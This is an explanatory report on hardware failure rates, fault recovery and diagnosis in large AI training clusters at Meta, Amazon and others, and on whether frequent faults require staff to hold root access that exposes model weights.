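# GPU Failures in AI Training Clusters and the Case for Staff Access to the Servers

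## Why one fault stops a training run, and what access to a server means

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of servers connected by a shared high-speed network. Each server usually holds eight GPUs, the processors that do nearly all the arithmetic, plus ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs to train its Llama 3 405B language model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes later work at Meta on a cluster about six times that size.

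At this scale, something fails at least every few hours. A person or a program then has to find the bad server and replace it, usually by logging in to it with full administrative privileges. Anyone with those privileges can also copy the weights of the model being trained, which are the billions of learned numbers that make it work. A company that fears theft wants very few people to have such access, but it also wants its cluster to keep running.

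### One job, every GPU at once

A model this large does not fit in the memory of one GPU, so engineers divide the work. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods, which big runs combine. Data parallelism gives each of several groups of GPUs a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data. Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers of the model on different GPUs, and tensor parallelism splits a single layer across several GPUs.

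Training then goes in steps, each about 20 seconds long in Meta's largest tests. In every step, the GPUs run their data through the model and calculate gradients, which are small corrections to each weight. The groups add their gradients together in an all-reduce, which leaves every group with the same total. They all apply the same correction and start the next step, a method called synchronous training.

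A dead GPU never delivers its gradients, so the total never arrives and all the other GPUs wait. The job cannot continue without it because the communication software typically has to be given the full list of members at the start, as Salpekar and colleagues explain. The whole job has to stop, reconnect and restart. *Fault-tolerant training*, an engineering post from the GPU rental company Nebius, gives the example of a 1,024-GPU cluster in which one failure leaves 1,023 healthy GPUs idle. Meta has built a system in which only the copy of the model with the dead GPU drops out, but most large systems still train fully synchronously.

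A slow GPU does less damage, but it can keep doing it for weeks. Each exchange runs at the pace of the slowest GPU, which is often the same one. *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) reports a case where a single GPU came last in its group in 98% of iterations. Lin and colleagues simulated how fast 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, would have run if no GPU had lagged behind the others. Each job used at least 128 GPUs, and 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than in the simulation. Much of the delay came from uneven division of the work, uneven text lengths and pauses while the software cleaned up its memory, and faulty servers were not a significant cause. A slow job is therefore weak evidence of a faulty server, which makes faulty servers harder to spot.

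To limit the work lost when a run halts, the job every so often saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimizer state (the running record the training algorithm needs to continue). After a fault, the job loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since.

### What breaks

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, sorted 11 months of failures on two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. Their categories, with one addition, cover most of what goes wrong:

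- GPU compute: the processor hangs, or returns errors in place of results.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM): the memory inside the GPU package, which holds the weights during training. Built-in error correction repairs a single flipped bit. Two flips in the same small block can kill the program that was using it, often without disabling the GPU.
- NVLink: the fast connection between GPUs in the same server. A failed link cuts a GPU off from its neighbours.
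- PCIe: the connection between the GPUs and the rest of the server. When it fails, the operating system can lose the GPU altogether, and engineers say that the GPU has fallen off the bus.
- Network links: the cables, switches and network cards between servers. A link can break for good, or drop out briefly and come back.
- Storage: a disk or shared file system stops responding, and the job can no longer read its data or save checkpoints.
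- Silent data corruption, the addition: a chip produces wrong numbers and raises no error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during the training of its Gemini model.

### How often it happens

*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates one failure per 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, for each H100. The H100 was NVIDIA's main training GPU in 2023 and 2024. The time between failures for a whole job is 50,000 hours divided by the number of GPUs, so a job on 1,000 GPUs has a failure every 50 hours, a job on 10,000 every 5 hours and a job on 100,000 every 30 minutes.

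Epoch AI derived the figure from Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. According to Nebius, about 78% of those came from hardware, so the 50,000 hours describe how often the whole system fails, including its software, rather than how long a GPU lasts. Failure rates vary between clusters. The rates that Kokolis and colleagues measured on their two clusters work out to one failure per 30,000 and one per 82,000 GPU-hours, although the company and the type of GPU were the same. A Nebius customer with 3,000 GPUs averaged 33 hours between infrastructure failures, or about 100,000 GPU-hours.

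| GPUs in the job | One failure per 30,000 GPU-hours | One failure per 50,000 GPU-hours | One failure per 100,000 GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

Even these ranges may be too narrow. Kokolis and colleagues also report an average of 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs, although the higher of their two cluster-wide failure rates would predict about 29 hours. It seems safest to treat all such figures as accurate to within a factor of a few.

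The division also assumes that faults strike independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process). On that assumption, a job with 100,000 GPUs has about a one in seven chance of getting through an hour without a failure. Real faults are less evenly spread. On the larger Meta research cluster, the rate ranged from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024. The average still works for planning, but if a few bad servers cause many of the faults, removing them prevents more failures than the average suggests, and putting one back too early causes more.

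The failure rate also determines how often a run should save a checkpoint. Epoch AI writes the share of time lost as c/t + gλt/2, where c is the time to save a checkpoint, t the time between checkpoints, g the number of GPUs and λ the failure rate per GPU. The first term is time spent saving, and the second is time spent repeating work, since a fault happens on average halfway between two checkpoints. The loss is smallest at t = √(2c/(gλ)). For Llama 3, with a save time of about 2.5 seconds, that means a checkpoint every 4 minutes and a loss of about 2.1%. With 100,000 GPUs and the same save time, it means a checkpoint every minute and a half and a loss of about 5%. The formula leaves out the time the job needs to restart, which was the larger loss at Meta's largest scale.

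### Three tasks after a fault

Fixing a failure involves three separate tasks. Job recovery means restarting the training run. Server repair means returning the withdrawn server to working order by resetting it, reinstalling its software or replacing parts. Root-cause diagnosis means finding out why the fault happened.

Job recovery is urgent because thousands of GPUs are waiting. Quite often, nothing needs repair. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two reports of how often a restart is enough. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware cleared 22.7% of failures, while in a study with 256 GPUs, the share that a restart can clear was 73%. The clusters were very different, and the share elsewhere could be anywhere in between. In *Leto*'s own test on 64 GPUs, with a good existing recovery method, getting back to work took 88 seconds, including 35 to set up and load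 the checkpoint and 53 to repeat lost work. When the hardware is broken, a spare server takes the faulty one's place in the job.

Server repair can then wait if there are enough spares. Epoch AI gives the example of a cluster of a million GPUs, or 125,000 servers, that loses 20 servers an hour. If a replacement takes a day, the cluster needs 480 spares, which is under half a percent of its servers. If it takes a week, the share rises to about 2.7%, which is a significant expense at this scale but does not stop training.

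Root-cause diagnosis is the slowest and least certain of the tasks. Kokolis and colleagues give the example of a timeout, where a GPU reports that a joint operation has not finished after several minutes. A network cable may have failed, or another GPU may never have started the operation because it was stuck loading data. In the second case, the GPU that reported the timeout is healthy. They recommend ruling out possible causes one by one.

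The job does not have to wait for that answer, because an operator (the company that runs and repairs the servers) can take a server out of use on suspicion alone. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that operators exclude servers for confirmed faults, for poor performance and sometimes as a precaution, so an excluded server may not be defective. Automatic health checks trigger many of these exclusions. Passive checks read error counters and logs while jobs run, and active checks run test workloads on idle servers.

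If a GPU fails every half hour, a job has to recover within that time. For server repair, the failure rate mostly determines how many spares are needed, and for diagnosis it determines how long the queue is. Anyone who argues from this failure rate that staff need full access to the servers still has to show which of these tasks requires a person with full privileges.

### Layers of access

"Access to a server" can mean several things. Many cloud companies divide a physical server into virtual machines, which are software imitations of a computer. The root (administrator) account inside a virtual machine has full control of that machine only. Host root is full control of the server's own operating system, which runs beneath any virtual machines.

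The server also has two smaller computers besides the host. The first is the management controller, or BMC, a chip on the server's board for remote administration. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes it as separate from the operating system and able to work even when the server is shut down, and the NSA warns that its firmware is highly privileged. Staff can use the BMC to power a dead server off and on or read its sensors without logging in to the host. The second is the processor on an advanced network card. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the guide to its BlueField cards, all network traffic to the host can pass through this processor. The last layer is physical access to the hardware.

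Who controls each layer depends on how the lab gets its computers. A lab that owns them is its own operator. A lab may also rent virtual machines as a tenant, or rent whole servers without a virtual machine layer, which is called bare metal.

| Layer | What it allows | Lab owns the cluster | Lab rents virtual machines | Lab rents bare metal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root inside a virtual machine | Control of that virtual machine only | Lab, if it uses them | Lab | Lab, if it sets any up |
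| Host root | Control of everything that runs on the server | Lab's infrastructure staff | Operator | Lab, sometimes the operator too |
| Management controller | Power, reset, start-up and sensors | Lab's infrastructure staff | Operator | Operator |
| Network card processor | Control of the server's network traffic | Lab's infrastructure staff | Operator | Operator, if the card shuts out host root |
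| Hands on the hardware | Replacing parts, attaching devices | Lab's technicians and hardware vendors | Operator | Operator |

The bare-metal column needs the most care, because control of the network card and root access to the host both vary. Lambda, another company that rents out GPUs, gives its bare-metal tenants direct use of the processors, memory and GPUs. It keeps control of the management controller and the network card, and uses them to monitor and repair servers. But Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) point out in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that BlueField network cards, in the mode that uses their own processor, trust the host's administrator by default, and in a rented cluster that administrator is often the tenant. The operator has to switch on a restricted mode to keep the tenant out of the card. Nanos and colleagues also write that leading AI labs take bare metal and generally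 allow the operator read-only access to the host. But on one cluster they tested, a single key belonging to the provider gave root access to every server.

The virtual machine column also has exceptions. For example, Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot log in to the host.

### Why host root exposes the weights

A company can encrypt its weights on disk and on the network, but it has to decrypt them before a GPU can compute with them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for calculating on encrypted data are not yet practical for models of this size. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory for as long as the model runs. On an ordinary server, the operating system manages that memory, and anyone with host root controls the operating system. That person can read the memory of a running program or take the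 checkpoint files that the program writes.

Pipeline and tensor parallelism split a model's weights across servers, so one server in a large run may hold only a slice of the model. This gives the weights limited protection, because repair staff need access to whichever server fails next, and their privileges therefore tend to cover the whole cluster. A complete checkpoint also holds all the slices together.

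A lab that rents servers also has to trust the operator's staff. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* says that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute provider. The post also accuses Anthropic of probably breaking its own security policy, and Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, replied with a note. Whether or not the accusation is correct, the general point holds for any lab whose provider has root access to the host.

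Confidential computing can partly protect a model from people with access to the server. It runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, a region of the hardware that the host's operating system cannot read. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* states that even administrators with full system privileges cannot access a model inside one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends the technique against both intruders and insiders, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists it among the priorities for the field. The Google DeepMind paper describes running a finished model this way as the easier case, though in principle the technique also covers training. According to *CloakLM* (2026), confidential computing does not stop an attacker who has already reached the GPU's memory from reconstructing the model.

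Trusted execution environments can also make servers harder to repair. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list debugging tools, traces and performance counters among the things these environments switch off, and an engineer would use those tools when a job fails for no visible reason.

Two questions remain: whether frequent faults force operators to keep host root access for their staff, and whether automation can replace the people who now use it. Answering the second may not settle the first, because an operator might automate nearly every repair and still keep root access for the few servers the software can't fix.

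## Meta's training runs, from Llama 3 to 100,000 GPUs

In July 2024, Meta described the Llama 3 405B run, the source of Epoch AI's failure estimate. The run used 16,384 H100 GPUs and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

Meta still reported an effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, of over 90%. That means the 466 stops took up less than about 130 hours of the 54 days, or less than 17 minutes each on average, including the work the job had to repeat. An engineer who has to wake up, log in, find the bad server and restart the job would often need longer than that. Software did nearly all of this work, and Meta counted only three occasions that needed "significant manual intervention".

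### What the three interventions leave out

The count of three interventions in the training run covers job recovery and excludes server repair. Some of the withdrawn servers will have needed a technician to fit a new GPU or cable.

People also did smaller tasks that may not have counted as "significant", such as hunting for slow GPUs. Meta's tools picked out the communications most likely to be causing a delay, and engineers could usually find the slow GPU by investigating the first few. They could also turn on more detailed tracing through a configuration change, without stopping the job. This kind of diagnosis needs data from the servers but doesn't necessarily require logging in to one.

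Meta's automated maintenance used host root even though the count was low. It upgraded firmware and the Linux kernel across the cluster, which requires full privileges on each server. The maintenance program had those privileges, and presumably so did anyone who could change it.

### What stopped Llama 3

Meta's table of causes contains a misprint that the press copied. The table attributes 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, the largest cause. That is 35.3%, but the table gives 30.1%. The count must be correct, because the table's counts add up to 419 while its percentages add up to only 95%. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* repeats the 30.1%, along with Meta's statement that GPU problems of all kinds caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions. That total contains the same error and should be 64%, based on the counts.

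The share of interruptions caused by hardware of any kind is less clear. Meta originally put it at about 78%, but excluding only software bugs, software dependencies and unexplained timeouts from the table leaves 85%. Meta (2025) later gave the share as over 66%, and *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, a set of conference slides by Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), puts it above 70%. Meta's staff seem to differ on which causes count as hardware, but hardware caused most of the interruptions on any of these counts.

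### A larger run with a lower failure rate

Salpekar and colleagues report that a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. They do not name the model, but it may be Llama 4 Behemoth, which Quirk and colleagues list as a run on 32,000 H100s. The job's interruption rate was about 40% lower than Llama 3's, which was 3.8 (419 interruptions over 54 days on 2,048 servers).

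The job used twice as many servers as Llama 3 and stopped slightly more often, about once every 2.6 hours. But effective training time rose to between 95% and 97%, so each stop must have wasted less training time.

The causes changed as well. The table below compares the main ones by interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, calculated from the published counts and the overall rates.

| Cause | Llama 3, count and share | Llama 3, rate | 32,000-GPU run, count and share | 32,000-GPU run, rate |
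| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty GPU compute | 148 (35.3%) | 1.34 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.17 |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17.2%) | 0.65 | 155 (22.9%) | 0.53 |
| PCIe devices | no separate entry | – | 122 (18.0%) | 0.41 |
| Software bugs | 54 (12.9%) | 0.49 | 48 (7.1%) | 0.16 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8.4%) | 0.32 | 36 (5.3%) | 0.12 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 0.29 | 42 (6.2%) | 0.14 |
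| Communication timeouts | 7 (1.7%) | 0.06 | 61 (9.0%) | 0.21 |
| Silent data corruption (later run: and numerical errors) | 6 (1.4%) | 0.05 | 37 (5.5%) | 0.13 |
| Disks | 3 (0.7%) | 0.03 | 30 (4.4%) | 0.10 |
| All causes, including smaller ones | 419 | 3.8 | 678 | 2.3 |

GPU memory faults now lead the list because the rate of GPU compute faults fell to about an eighth of its earlier level, while the rate of memory faults fell only a little. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop in compute faults to work on specific ways in which the GPUs failed and to "aggressive isolation" of GPUs that malfunctioned. Some of the drop may also come from Meta sorting similar faults differently in the two tables.

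The second explanation matters more for the question of access, because an operator can isolate a GPU without knowing what is wrong with it. If isolation accounted for much of the improvement, Meta made its cluster more reliable partly by taking servers out of service sooner.

For most of the other causes, automation was enough to keep the job going. Many of the PCIe failures involved disks that a firmware bug had locked into read-only mode, and others involved GPUs that reported memory or parity errors. In both cases, software detected the affected servers and removed them. Software also handled Linux kernel faults, which usually went away after a reboot. Someone still had to work out that the locked disks shared a firmware bug, and the disks then needed corrected firmware, but neither task held up the training run.

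### Seven servers that corrupted the model

Numerical errors or silent data corruption stopped the job 37 times, and Meta traced all 37 stops to seven of about 4,000 servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days.

Some of these faults produce a NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for something like zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can spread through the all-reduce to every copy of the model. The NaN at least makes the fault visible. The others produce wrong numbers that look normal, and Meta noticed them only when the model did badly in an evaluation, after the numbers had already passed through the gradient exchange.

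The seven servers stopped the job an average of about five times each. If Meta had caught each server the first time, it would have avoided 30 of the 37 interruptions. That is only about 4% of all the interruptions in the run, but these cases took up a disproportionate amount of staff time. They can also damage the model itself, whereas a crash only wastes time.

Salpekar and colleagues describe in detail one case involving a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters. Some layers of such a model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. In one expert in one layer, 32 neighbouring parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers looked up which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

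This is probably the best example in Meta's data of a fault that needed skilled people, but it's less clear that those people needed host root. In the first half of the investigation, a person or a program had to look at the model's weights and see that 32 of them had jumped. The team that trains the model can do that with a checkpoint, which it already has. The second half was about one server, which Meta could by then take out of the job and test without the model on it.

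### Replaying the same training on one server

To catch such servers sooner, Meta built a test that runs a small piece of training on a single server and checks whether the result is exactly right. Ordinary training is hard to check this way because it doesn't give exactly the same result twice. A GPU rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and fast GPU code doesn't always add in the same order. A small difference between two servers' results therefore doesn't show that either server is faulty.

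Meta's test removes these harmless differences. It gives every run the same data in the same order. It also turns off optimizations in the attention calculation, forces NVIDIA's neural network library to use only methods that give repeatable results, and disables the feature that picks the fastest method at run time. After a fixed number of steps, every healthy server should hold an identical checkpoint. A server whose checkpoint differs from the others has made an arithmetic error.

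The test's main strength is that it needs no prior knowledge of what the fault looks like. It should also work with any model, since it only compares servers with one another. An operator could therefore run it on a throwaway model and keep the real weights off the suspect machine. However, it can miss servers that corrupt data only occasionally. A server that makes one error a week will pass most short tests, and a fault that depends on particular data or temperatures may not appear. Salpekar and colleagues give no figure for how many bad servers the test catches or misses, so it's hard to say how much manual work it saves.

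### Finding the GPU that the others are waiting for

When a training run hangs, the symptoms look much the same on every GPU. If one GPU freezes just before a joint operation with the seven others in its server, those seven wait for it. GPUs in other servers are due to exchange gradients with those seven, so they wait too, and soon all 32,000 GPUs report that they are waiting for another GPU.

Meta's tool for this problem reads tracing data from the communication software, which records when each GPU starts and finishes a joint operation, or collective. The data take up less than 1 MB per GPU and sit in the server's ordinary memory. Every 5 to 20 seconds the tool fetches the latest data from all GPUs. When the job hangs, it then works in two stages:

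1. It builds a graph of the collectives, with a link from each one to any other that it is waiting for. Most collectives in a hung job are waiting for another one to finish. The ones at the ends of the graph are not, so these are the places where the job is really stuck.
2. For each of those collectives, it builds a second graph, this time of the GPUs taking part. The data show whether a GPU never joined the operation or joined and then made no progress. The GPUs at the ends of this graph are the ones that all the others are waiting for.

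In the example, the first graph leads from the gradient exchange back to the operation inside the one server, and the second leads to the frozen GPU. The whole analysis takes under 5 seconds, even for a job on 32,000 GPUs.

The tool uses a different method when the job is slow but still moving. It adds up how long each GPU spent in collectives and looks for the GPU with the lowest total, because a GPU that arrives after the others are ready spends almost no time waiting. The method finds servers that are slow enough to delay the others during training. Amazon's Guard system also covers how to test such servers once they are out of the job.

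To test the tool, Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures over several days in dozens of training jobs, each with hundreds of GPUs. All of these failures made the job hang. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the remaining 2.2%, or about 33 cases, it gave a short list that included the right server. In most of these cases, data failed to pass between two GPUs and the trace could not show whether the sender or the receiver was at fault.

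These are very good results, but the test was easier than a real training run. The engineers chose which faults to inject, the jobs were perhaps a hundredth of the size of the real one, and the test didn't include slow servers or silent corruption. Still, a short list is often good enough, because an operator with spare servers can replace both suspected servers and find out later which one was bad. ByteDance's ByteRobust does roughly this.

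Salpekar and colleagues call this "root cause analysis", though the tool finds only the fault's location, which is all that job recovery needs. It can show that GPU 5 in a certain server never joined an operation, but not whether the cause was a memory error, a driver bug or a loose cable.

### At 100,000 GPUs

Llama 4's pre-training used 100,000 GPUs, according to a talk abstract from the engineering conference @Scale. A job of that size fails more often and takes longer to restart than a smaller one.

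Salpekar and colleagues broke down the restart time, which was up to 10 minutes in total. Giving back all the job's GPUs and requesting a new set from Meta's internal cloud could take five minutes, but keeping a few spare GPUs on standby removed most of this delay. Reconnecting the GPUs to one another took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's improved version of the communication software. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare data.

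They expect a failure every 18 minutes at this scale. If restarting takes 10 of those minutes, only 8 are left for training, or 44% of the time. More than half of a 100,000-GPU cluster would in effect be wasted. The 44% is slightly optimistic, because it doesn't account for the training steps that the job has to repeat after it loads its last checkpoint.

Meta's answer was to stop restarting the whole job. In its system, called Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism, the cluster trains 12 full copies of the model, or replicas, on 8,192 GPUs each. If a GPU dies, the following happens:

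1. The other replicas notice that one replica has not answered for 60 seconds and drop it from the gradient exchange.
2. They repeat the failed step if they need to and carry on with 11 replicas.
3. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement server and restarts.
4. It copies the current weights directly from the healthy replicas, which is much faster than loading them from storage.
5. It rejoins at the next step but contributes a gradient of zero.

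Without the last step, the other replicas would have to wait for the returning one. While it copies the weights from the end of, say, step 99, the others are already working on step 100. The returning replica has done no training in step 100, so it adds zero to the total. But it receives the same total as the others and applies the same correction, so it ends step 100 with exactly the same weights.

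The hard part was the gradient exchange. NVIDIA's communication library runs mostly on the GPUs, which are fast but bad at handling exceptions, such as a participant dropping out partway through. Meta wrote its own version for the exchange between replicas. The server's CPU controls which replicas take part, and the GPU only moves and adds the gradients. In tests, it was about as fast as NVIDIA's.

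### How solid is the 80%?

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this system raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. Out of every 18 minutes, all 12 replicas train for 8 minutes, all of them stall for 3, and 11 of the 12 train for the other 7. That gives (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, which is 80%. The formula in the paper mistakenly has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%, but the stated result is right.

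The 3-minute figure is partly a forecast. In the one full-scale test, on 98,000 GPUs, the engineers killed a replica and the whole run stalled for about 3 minutes, then stalled again for about 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. A bug and a feature that prevents sudden swings in power use caused half of the first stall. The engineers have found fixes for both, which would cut the two stalls to about 3 minutes in total, but they had not yet been able to book the cluster for another test. With the stalls as measured, the same calculation gives about 72%, still far better than 44%.

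Training with a missing replica could also harm the model, since each step then uses less data. Meta tested this on 256 GPUs with small mixture-of-experts models, killing up to three replicas at a time. The finished models were about as good as those from undisturbed runs, although progress fluctuated slightly more during training. Repeating a 100,000-GPU run several times to check whether the same holds at that scale would be too expensive.

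The 18-minute figure deserves more discussion than it gets in the paper. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 servers, so one failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day, or 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers. That is almost three times the rate of 2.3 in the same paper for the 32,000-GPU run. At that lower rate, the larger cluster would have a failure only every 50 minutes.

The paper doesn't explain the difference. It describes the 18 minutes as an estimate from Meta's studies in one place and as a result from production data in another. The rate works out to one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours. Kokolis and colleagues measured the same rate on the worse of their two research clusters, so the estimate may have come from there. A new cluster spread over several buildings could also fail more often.

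The argument depends heavily on the failure rate used. With a failure every 50 minutes and a 10-minute restart, ordinary synchronous training would also reach 80% effective training time, or (50 − 10)/50. Lowering the big cluster's failure rate to that of the smaller one would help about as much as using fault-tolerant replicas. Doing both would raise effective training time to about 93%. An operator therefore has a lot to gain from finding and removing bad servers, even if its software recovers quickly from every fault.

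### Prometheus and its idle GPUs

Meta's newest large cluster is Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes it as hundreds of thousands of GPUs across several buildings, with a planned total of about a million. Meta used the first phase to train its Muse models. The GPUs are a newer generation than the H100, and 72 of them share one NVLink network, compared with eight in an H100 server.

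The new hardware was very unreliable at first. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade article that relays reporting by The Register and Meta, gives about 1,000 interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs in the first phase. A major cause was the NVLink network, which has more than 600,000 connections. Even a slight loss of signal quality can make a connection drop and recover repeatedly. Meta added continuous monitoring and stress tests that find weak connections before a system goes into use. Over the following year, interruptions fell by 99%, to about 11 a day per 8,000 GPUs.

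Lee and colleagues report an average of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours during the training of Muse Wonder, Meta's flagship model. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000. The earlier rate would mean about four interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, not 11. The two daily counts may cover different periods or kinds of interruption. By either count, Prometheus was less reliable than the 32,000-GPU run, which averaged about 83,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Meta's target is 100,000 GPU-hours. Each new generation of hardware seems to bring new faults, and the operator has to learn about them before it can automate the response.

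Press coverage reported that over 11% of the GPUs in Prometheus are broken or idle. Nearly all of these are probably idle on purpose. In each group of 72 GPUs, 64 work and eight (11.1%) are hot spares, ready to take over when one of the 64 fails.

Quirk and colleagues explain in their conference slides how Meta chose this number. They model a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs in racks of 72, where each tray of two GPUs fails once every 20,000 hours, a whole rack fails once every 10,000 hours, and a repair takes 24 hours on average. On these figures, only about 0.4% of the GPUs would be out for repair at any moment. That is close to the share of spares in Epoch AI's example of a cluster where replacements take a day.

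Meta holds back so many more because a spare is most useful on the same NVLink network as the GPU it replaces, so every rack needs its own. The alternative is to use all 72 GPUs in each rack and keep whole racks in reserve. In the model, that would set aside only 8.6% of the cluster, while Meta's arrangement sets aside 11.1% within the racks plus 1.4% in spare racks. Meta's arrangement still produces about 2% more useful output, mainly because the working GPUs can use the electricity that the idle ones do not need. The 11% is therefore a poor measure of how often GPUs fail, because Meta might keep fewer spares if it had surplus power.

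The idle GPUs also affect how to read Meta's efficiency figures. Lee and colleagues report "goodput", a measure of useful work, of more than 85% for pre-training and more than 90% for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. If only 64 of every 72 GPUs (89%) work at a time, the reinforcement learning figure must exclude the idle ones. If they were counted, the pre-training figure would be closer to 76%.

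The 24-hour repair time is an average over repairs that software completes by itself and repairs that go to staff as tickets. Quirk and colleagues do not give the proportions, but they found that the mix makes little difference to their results as long as the average stays the same.

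## Amazon's Guard system: servers that pass their checks and still run slowly

Nearly all the faults in Meta's tables stopped the job, so Meta knew something had broken. A server that only slows down can stay in a job for weeks before anyone notices. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team that trains foundation models on thousands of GPUs dealt with such servers. The paper calls a server grey if it passes the standard health checks but runs slowly under a real training load. The team's Guard system looks for grey servers during a job, removes them and tests them before they can return.

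### How a slow server passes its tests

Operators commonly run two tests before adding a server to a job. A burn-in test makes each GPU do heavy arithmetic for a short time. A communication test sends data between GPUs for a few seconds and checks that the data arrive correctly. These tests can show that the hardware works, but not how fast it will run after several hours of training.

One of the paper's examples is a failed network adapter. Each GPU normally has its own, and when GPU 7's fails, NVIDIA's communication library reroutes that GPU's traffic through another adapter, usually GPU 0's. No hardware alarm goes off, and the communication test still passes because the data still arrive. But one adapter now carries twice the traffic, and every other GPU in the job has to wait for it. Fixing such a fault cut the training step from 8.7 to 8.4 seconds in one of Amazon's jobs. A 3.4% loss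 like that would waste almost two days of a 54-day run like Llama 3's.

Heat can cause larger slowdowns, because GPUs lower their clock speed when they get too hot. Liu and colleagues list a GPU at 77°C that ran at 1.38 GHz, 28% slower than one at 50°C, which ran at 1.93 GHz. The hot GPU reported no error. A short burn-in test can end before a clogged filter or a weak fan makes a GPU overheat. Other GPUs drew 10–15% less power than the cluster average and did less arithmetic, although their clock speed and utilization looked normal. Some slowdowns needed no repair because they came from poor CPU settings, which reduced training speed by up to 15%.

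Backup mechanisms are a common reason such faults stay hidden, as *MCCL* (2026) also notes. *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Microsoft's Azure cloud. GPU memory has spare rows that take over from failing ones. Real workloads ran more slowly on 5.6% of the servers that had used spare rows for one to ten errors, and on 83.3% of those with more than ten errors.

Xiong and colleagues also found a fault that slowed some GPUs only when they computed and communicated at the same time. These GPUs passed separate tests of computing and communication. The researchers ran six common workloads on servers that had slowed down, and about a fifth of the servers were slow on only one workload. A useful test therefore has to resemble the job that the server will run.

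### How common are grey servers?

The published figures differ widely. At ByteDance, Lin and colleagues found that individual bad workers (each one GPU and the process that controls it) caused most of the delay in only 1.7% of slow jobs, or about 22 of the 3,079 jobs they studied in total. But those jobs took 3.04 times as long as they should have, compared with an average of 1.28 times for slow jobs.

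*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 392 small test jobs, each run on a single server in a shared cluster at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company. Six of the jobs slowed down. In four of them, other programs were competing for the server's processors, and only two (0.5% of the 392) had a slow GPU. By contrast, Xiong and colleagues report that Microsoft's tests identified 10.36% of servers as defective.

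These studies measure slightly different things. ByteDance already ran health checks, which would have removed many bad servers before the jobs started, while Microsoft's figure counts the servers that such tests caught. Still, the difference between under 1% and about 10% greatly affects how much an operator can trust an alarm.

### Comparing a server with its neighbours

Every 30 to 60 seconds, Guard collects each GPU's temperature, clock speed, power draw and utilization, along with the errors, speed and status of the network adapters. It compares these readings with those from other servers in the same job.

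*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) explains why fixed limits work badly. A GPU temperature of 70°C is abnormal in a job where the GPUs run at 1,350 MHz, but normal in one where they run at 1,800 MHz. Servers in the same job do similar work at the same time, so a server that differs from the rest is suspect whatever the normal temperature is. The Minder system, which ByteDance had used for over a year by 2024, finds the faulty machine in 3.6 seconds on average, while engineers used to need more than half an hour.

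This method can't find a problem that all the servers share. If every server in a job has the same poor processor settings, for example, they all look normal next to one another.

Wu and colleagues also point out that one slow GPU lowers the utilization of all the others, because GPUs wait for each other, so utilization is little help in locating the fault. Clock speed and temperature should be more useful, since a healthy GPU doesn't overheat from waiting.

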